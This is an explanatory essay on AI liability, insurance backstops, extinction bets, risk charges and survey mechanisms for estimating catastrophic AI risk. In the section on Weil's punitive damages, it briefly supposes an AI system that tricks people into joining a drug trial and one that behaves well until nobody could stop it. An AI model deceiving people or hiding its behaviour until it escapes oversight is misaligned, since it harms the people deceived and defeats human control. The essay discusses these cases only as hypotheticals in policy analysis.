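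CSIS proposes that governments license independent verification organizations to check what developers say about themselves. The non-profit Fathom, which sponsored the CSIS paper, devised this model. Connecticut has passed a law to license up to five such organizations in a voluntary pilot from July 2027. A company that passes verification can use the result as evidence in court.

Verification addresses the problem of private information. It would reassure an insurer that feared test results were being hidden, but not one that had read the same results and drawn a different conclusion.

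The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk, so they would have to estimate the disputed probability themselves. A verifier who puts the yearly chance of a $100 billion loss at 0.1 percent would weigh an expected loss of $100 million a year against those benefits, while one who puts it at 1 percent would weigh $1 billion.

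Carpenter and colleagues propose a yearly AI exercise modelled on the Treasury's terrorism scenarios. The whole terrorism programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run, so the AI exercise would probably be worth trying even if it clarified only how large losses could be.

### A layered backstop

CSIS recommends a federal backstop for losses too large for private insurers. It would pay only after private insurers and the industry have paid their shares, as in the nuclear scheme. CSIS prefers this to the terrorism scheme, which Trout and colleagues describe as a straight subsidy that appears to have created moral hazard. Congress would prepare the backstop now but commit to it only once better loss data are available. The law would also have to specify in advance which AI failures count, how large the losses must be and which official certifies them.

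To see who would bear a mistake about the probability, suppose that five developers face a combined 0.1 percent chance a year that one of them causes a $30 billion accident. The developer responsible pays the first $100 million as a deductible. Private insurers pay the next $400 million. All five developers then share the next $9.5 billion equally through retrospective premiums, and the government pays the remaining $20 billion. The table shows what each layer should expect to pay per year if the estimate is right, and if the true chance is ten times higher. (The figures are only for illustration.)

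| Layer | Payment after the accident | Expected yearly cost at 0.1% | Expected yearly cost at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductible | $0.1 billion | $0.1 million | $1 million |
| Private insurers | $0.4 billion | $0.4 million | $4 million |
| Industry pool | $9.5 billion | $9.5 million | $95 million |
| Government | $20 billion | $20 million | $200 million |
| Total | $30 billion | $30 million | $300 million |

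The mistake understates the expected cost by $270 million a year. The government bears two thirds of that, the industry pool nearly a third, and private insurers about 1 percent. The error has little effect on insurers' prices. If they hold $400 million of capital at a cost of 10 percent, they charge $40.4 million when they should charge $44 million. If the government charges a fee equal to its estimate of the expected cost, it collects $20 million a year for cover that should be priced at $200 million. If it charges nothing upfront, as in the terrorism scheme, taxpayers bear the full $200 million unless the government recovers the money later.

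The result depends on the size of the accident. In a $5 billion accident, the government would pay nothing and the pool would bear 90 percent of the mistake. A backstop therefore makes private cover easier to sell by making taxpayers bear the losses that people disagree about most.

The scheme also weakens the developer's reasons to take care. The developer that causes the $30 billion accident pays its $100 million deductible and its $1.9 billion share of the pool, or about 7 cents per dollar of harm. Without the scheme, a developer worth $5 billion would have paid 17 cents per dollar before going bankrupt, and one rich enough to cover the whole claim would have paid the full dollar. A precaution that reduced the damage from $30 billion to $20 billion would save the developer nothing, because the government would keep all the savings. The other four developers would have some reason to watch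 it, since each would owe $1.9 billion if it caused such an accident.

Trout and colleagues suggest that the government require security measures, disclosure and fees in return for its backstop. They also suggest that governments give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. No private inspector could produce these scores. In the example, the government has more at stake than everyone else combined, so it has the best reason to set the safety requirements.

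A government promise to pay for a $30 billion AI accident has an expected cost every year, even if the government never has to pay. A thriving private market for $50 million policies wouldn't remove that cost, because it wouldn't prevent such an accident. CSIS nevertheless says its backstop would cost nothing if AI turned out to be insurable. It is responding to the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who argued in May 2026 that worries about insurability are exaggerated and that a private market will develop as it did for cyber risks.

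Waiting for data is also less cautious than it sounds, because Congress would eventually have to set the terms of the government's layer while the probability was still in dispute. Incident reports could improve the estimates for the deductible and perhaps the private layer within a few years, but they would do very little to improve those for the government's layer.

According to CSIS, Chinese government guidelines from March 2026 call for a national risk-reserve system to support insurance in priority technology sectors. The guidelines' stated purpose is to speed up adoption. Such a reserve could make cover available even if nobody had priced the risk correctly, and the public would then pay for the error.

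A backstop can also expire, and the American terrorism scheme is due to in 2027. The House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 in June to extend the scheme through 2034 (Legal Newsline, *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism*, 2026), but it was still awaiting reauthorization in September (Hemenway, *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*, 2026). An insurer that relied on a similar backstop to sell AI cover would have to consider what it would owe if Congress let the backstop lapse.

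## Catastrophes too large for anyone to pay

A government can promise to cover a $30 billion accident because it can still tax and borrow afterwards. Some AI catastrophes would leave nobody able to keep such a promise, or nobody to receive the money. The argument that no one can insure against these has four steps:

1. Insurance moves money into the situation in which a loss occurs.
2. The money helps only if someone remains to pay it, someone remains to receive it, and there is still something to buy.
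3. In the worst AI catastrophes, at least one of these is missing.
4. Cover against those catastrophes is therefore worthless to the buyer, however likely they are.

The dispute over probability doesn't matter here, because a policy whose payout the buyer could never use is worth nothing whether the chance of a loss is 1 in a million or 1 in 2. An insurer could sell such a policy very cheaply because it would never have to pay, so a low price would not be evidence that the catastrophe was unlikely.

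The third step needs testing, because "too large to pay" can describe different kinds of events. Suppose an AI failure causes $200 billion of damage and bankrupts every insurer that covered it, while the rest of the economy carries on. Governments and other companies still have money, and victims could still spend any compensation they received. The argument fails in this case because the victims needed a payer with more capital, and how much capital a payer should hold depends on the probability of the catastrophe.

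Private insurers can cover much smaller losses than society as a whole can. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, said in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. At $10 million per life, that would cover 1,000 deaths. A million deaths would come to $10 trillion, which no company could pay and a large government could pay only in part.

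Suppose people survive but courts, banks and currencies don't. A claim for a million dollars would be useless, but a store of food, seeds and medicine would help a great deal. The argument therefore rules out payment in money but not in goods stockpiled beforehand. Such a stockpile is not much like an insurance policy, and how much to spend on it does depend on the probability of the catastrophe.

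Extinction would leave no one to receive a payment of any kind. Levine (2025) writes in *AI Insurance Is Expensive* that nobody will pay because there will be no humans left to sue. A government backstop would fail for the same reason.

### Why bets on extinction pay the pessimist first

A pessimist who won an ordinary bet on extinction could never collect, so the economist Bryan Caplan paid the pessimist in advance. Caplan (2017) sent $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI has ended the world by the start of 2030. Yudkowsky loses if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface then.

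The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would repay a mortgage either if the world ended. Doubling the money over 13 years is a return of about 5.5 percent a year after inflation. A pessimist who instead borrowed $100 at 2 percent after inflation would owe about $129 in 2030 if humanity survived, and nothing if it didn't. That loan is better for the pessimist than the bet, however likely extinction is. If ordinary loans cost 6 percent after inflation, the bet is the cheaper way to borrow, even for someone certain that humanity will survive. Caplan described the arrangement as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5 percent.

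The terms are also weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believed. He had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning his, so he half-jokingly wanted Caplan to bet on human survival. He added that the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong view about the date.

*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a similar bet with someone else, in which Caplan paid $250 for $500 back in under four years. That is a return of at least 19 percent a year after inflation, so a pessimist who could get an ordinary loan at a lower rate would have done better to borrow that way, whatever the chance of extinction. The sum is also small enough that both sides could value the publicity more than the money.

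A larger bet, for €10,000, runs to the end of 2027. According to *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, the optimist puts the yearly risk of extinction at 1 in 10 million. The pessimist expects AI to match human abilities within five years and thinks doom would then be about 90 percent likely. When opinions are this far apart, a huge range of terms would suit both sides, so the terms they choose reveal very little about what either believes.

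Caplan argues that people who really expected doom would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and says he has never met one who claimed to be doing this. But someone who puts the chance of doom at 20 percent still sees an 80 percent chance of having to repay the loan.

### Charging for the risk in advance

Insurance premiums fund claims, and they also encourage buyers to reduce risk if safer buyers pay less. That incentive would remain even if nobody could ever collect. Several proposals therefore charge for the risk without offering a payout, which makes the charge a Pigouvian tax, a tax set equal to the harm an activity imposes on others.

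In *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, the AI researcher Nate Soares argues that risking other people's lives without being able to pay for them is an indirect form of theft, and that developers should now pay everyone they endanger, while those people are alive to receive the money. One commenter objected that a scheme that pays out in advance isn't insurance. That seems right, since the money compensates people for bearing a risk and not for a loss.

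To see what developers might owe, suppose that each life is worth $10 million. Figures like this come from what people accept for small risks, such as $1,000 for an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death. With eight billion people, the charge is

yearly charge = yearly probability of extinction × 8 billion × $10 million

| Yearly probability | Total charge per year | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|
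| 1 in 10,000 | $8 trillion | $1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | $80 billion | $10 |
| 1 in 100 million | $800 million | 10 cents |

No AI industry could pay $8 trillion a year, so a charge that large would amount to a ban. A charge of $80 billion is more than twice Anthropic's annualized revenue in early 2026, but the largest developers could pay $800 million between them without much trouble. A tenfold disagreement about the probability changes this charge tenfold, whereas it sometimes hardly affected the price of the $2 billion policy described earlier, because capital made up most of that price.

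The annual figure also depends on how the world is valued. Another commenter on Soares's proposal started from a superforecaster estimate of a 0.38 percent chance of an AI apocalypse by 2100 and valued the world at 20 years of its economic output. This gave about $100 billion a year, which the commenter called a vast underestimate because it left out the value of human life. At $10 million per life, the same forecast gives about $4 trillion a year, which still excludes people who would never be born.

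The same commenter found a loophole. A developer that planned to keep 10 percent of the wealth created by superintelligent AI could offer to keep only 9 percent instead of paying the charge. On paper, the extra 1 percent would be worth far more than $100 billion, but the danger would be the same. Soares replied that he was stating a principle, not proposing a policy. In practice, he wants governments to enforce a halt to AI development.

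### Weil's punitive damages

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes charging developers punitive damages after a smaller accident that could have been much worse. In one example, an AI system runs a drug trial and tricks people into taking part. A hundred of them each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. The developer would pay that $2 billion too, as punitive damages of $20 million for each of the hundred.

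The $2 billion award matches the expected harm only if the developer was certain to face such a lawsuit. If similar systems lead to such a lawsuit only a tenth of the time, the award has to be $20 billion for the developer to expect to pay $2 billion. If they do so one time in 100, it has to be $200 billion, which most developers couldn't pay. Weil accepts that the method works badly if such "warning shots" are unlikely, and an AI system that behaved well until nobody could stop it would provide none.

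Developers might also learn to prevent the accidents that get them sued without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil replies in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that the damages should depend heavily on how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. Trout similarly argues that measures against insurable catastrophes should also reduce existential risk so far as the two are correlated, but nobody has measured how strong the link is.

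American courts or legislatures would have to change the rules on punitive damages. Courts normally award these damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to set them at a high multiple of ordinary damages. In Weil's example, the multiple would be 200. Weil was still promoting the idea in February 2026, in a talk listed as Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

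A jury would also have to settle the disputed probability. If it accepted an estimate from the developer's expert that was a thousand times lower, the punitive damages would fall from $2 billion to $2 million. Weil told AXRP that juries needn't be accurate as long as their errors aren't biased, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average. Juries should be helped by knowing how the system failed, which nobody knew when the developer released it, but a single failure will rarely resolve a thousandfold disagreement.

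The economist Robin Hanson had earlier suggested a fixed formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Damages would rise steeply with the number of items an accident matched on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil thinks this formula is fairly arbitrary and would still leave juries plenty of discretion, since an AI system can match an item such as self-improvement to a greater or lesser degree.

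### Trout's compulsory indemnity

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that juries' estimates would be erratic and that developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. Trout instead proposes a compulsory government programme in which developers would pay a fee for each large training run and the government would take over their liability for disasters. Trout acknowledges that governments couldn't pay after an existential catastrophe either, so for that risk the fee is purely a tax. Some of the money would fund safety research.

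A government agency would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely it was in a regular survey. Developers could reveal what their private test results implied about the risk without revealing the results.

Trout criticizes the nuclear indemnity scheme for basing its fees only on a reactor's power, which gave operators no reason to run their reactors more carefully. But Trout recommends basing the AI fee on how much computing power a training run uses, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. Two developers that trained equally large models would then pay the same fee even if one was far more careful, unless the survey also estimated each developer's risk separately.

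The survey has to give experts a reason to answer honestly when there may be nobody left to check their answers. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of an employee whose bonus depends on correctly forecasting whether the employer will go bankrupt. The bonus is worth something only if the company survives, so the employee does best to report no risk. Experts on extinction have the same incentive if they are paid later.

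### How the Bayesian Truth Serum works

Trout would pay the experts immediately, using the Bayesian Truth Serum. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) introduced this method, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted.

Suppose 100 experts have to say whether the yearly chance of some AI disaster is high (above 1 in a million) or low. Before looking at their own evidence, they all think it equally likely that 60 percent or 20 percent of the group will find the chance high. The survey then works as follows:

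1. Each expert answers "high" or "low".
2. Each expert predicts what share of the group will answer "high". Those whose own evidence points to "high" take this as a sign that others have seen similar evidence, and predict 50 percent. The rest predict 33 percent.
3. The organizers count the answers. Suppose that 60 percent of the experts say "high" and 40 percent say "low".
4. They average the predictions, using a geometric mean, and get 42.5 percent for "high" and 56.1 percent for "low".
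5. Each answer earns an information score, the natural logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share. "High" was more common than predicted and scores ln(60/42.5), or about +0.34. "Low" scores ln(40/56.1), or about −0.34.
6. Each expert also gets a prediction score, which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. It is −0.02 for those who predicted 50 percent and −0.15 for those who predicted 33 percent.
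7. The organizers add the two scores and pay each expert accordingly.

An expert who honestly answered "low" did badly here, but couldn't have known that in advance. The table shows the information score each expert should expect when answering.

| Expert's own evidence | Expected score for answering "high" | Expected score for answering "low" |
|---|---|---|
| Points to "high" | +0.11 | −0.19 |
| Points to "low" | −0.28 | +0.05 |

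Honest answers earn more in both rows. Someone who holds an opinion has a reason to think it is more common than others realize, so they expect their own answer to be the surprisingly common one.

But honest answers can still be wrong. The organizers compare answers only with each other, so the same answers would earn the same scores whether the true chance was 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion. If most experts had relied on the same flawed study, the method would reward them for honestly reporting their mistaken beliefs.

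According to *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016), the guarantee of honesty also requires a large group, evidence that is independent given the true state of the world, and a common prior, which the agreement theorem requires too. Lehmann notes that respondents in published datasets often start from very different beliefs. Honest answers also lose much of their advantage if people already know how opinion divides, according to *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026). Trout would therefore bar participants from surveying experts just before the government does, but other organizations regularly publish surveys of AI experts.

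Prelec (2019), in *“Truth serum” mechanisms for survey research*, adds that respondents must care only about their score, but a developer also cares about its fee. If a developer paid a fifth of the industry's $80 billion charge and could cut that charge by 1 percent with a low answer, it would save $160 million a year, so the reward for honesty would have to be larger than that.

Trout's other solution is to ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. This removes the developer's reason to understate the risk, but it could still raise its rivals' fees by exaggerating. Trout would also have independent experts greatly outnumber developers, and would fine anyone who colluded.

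There is little evidence that the method works. Lehmann found that most studies had told people that honest answers would earn the most, without explaining the scoring. Telling people this made their answers more accurate, but it would probably have done so with any scoring method they trusted. Lehmann concludes that policymakers shouldn't use such mechanisms yet.

### Whose probability, and why set a price at all?

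Even if every expert answers honestly, the government must still decide how to combine their answers. Suppose that 99 experts put the yearly chance of extinction at 1 in 100 million and one puts it at 1 in 10,000. The median gives a charge of $800 million, while the mean, about 1 in a million, gives $80 billion, so a single expert raises the charge a hundredfold if the government uses the mean.

Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on an estimate of that risk, at least implicitly. That is true, but some policies need a much less precise estimate. Suppose a safety rule would cost $100 million a year and halve the risk of extinction. If each life is valued at $10 million, the rule is worth having if the yearly chance of extinction is above 1 in 400 million, so all 100 experts should support it.

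Weil's better reply is that nobody knows how to write such a rule. Regulators would have to know both how large the risk is and which precautions work, whereas a developer that has to pay for the risk has a reason to find out. The case for prices is strongest while the useful precautions are unknown, and it weakens once someone discovers a cheap, effective one.

Some people object to setting any price. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, note that a company may treat a tax as a fee and carry on as before. They also argue that taxing some harms, such as discrimination, is wrong in principle because it implies that some amount is acceptable. The same could be said of a risk of killing everyone. But people already accept tiny risks from activities they have no part in, such as planes flying overhead, and many might consider a 1-in-100-million chance of extinction comparable.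 Few would accept a 1-in-100 chance for any sum, so whether a price is appropriate also depends on the disputed probability.

Developers could also avoid the charge by moving. Faivre and Cen warn that taxes on data centres encourage companies to train models where taxes are lower. If developers left the United States to avoid an $80 billion charge, Americans would face the same risk of extinction and collect none of the money. Governments also have a reason to set the charge too low. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, so a government that counted only their lives would charge about $3.4 billion instead of $80 billion.

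Faivre and Cen suggest taxing the use of AI services, because customers are harder to move than data centres. A developer that wanted American customers would then have to pay the tax no matter where it trained its models. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce each other's damages awards, but doubts that it is feasible. Safety rules and bans would also push developers abroad if only one country adopted them, so this objection is a reason to seek international agreement whichever approach governments choose.
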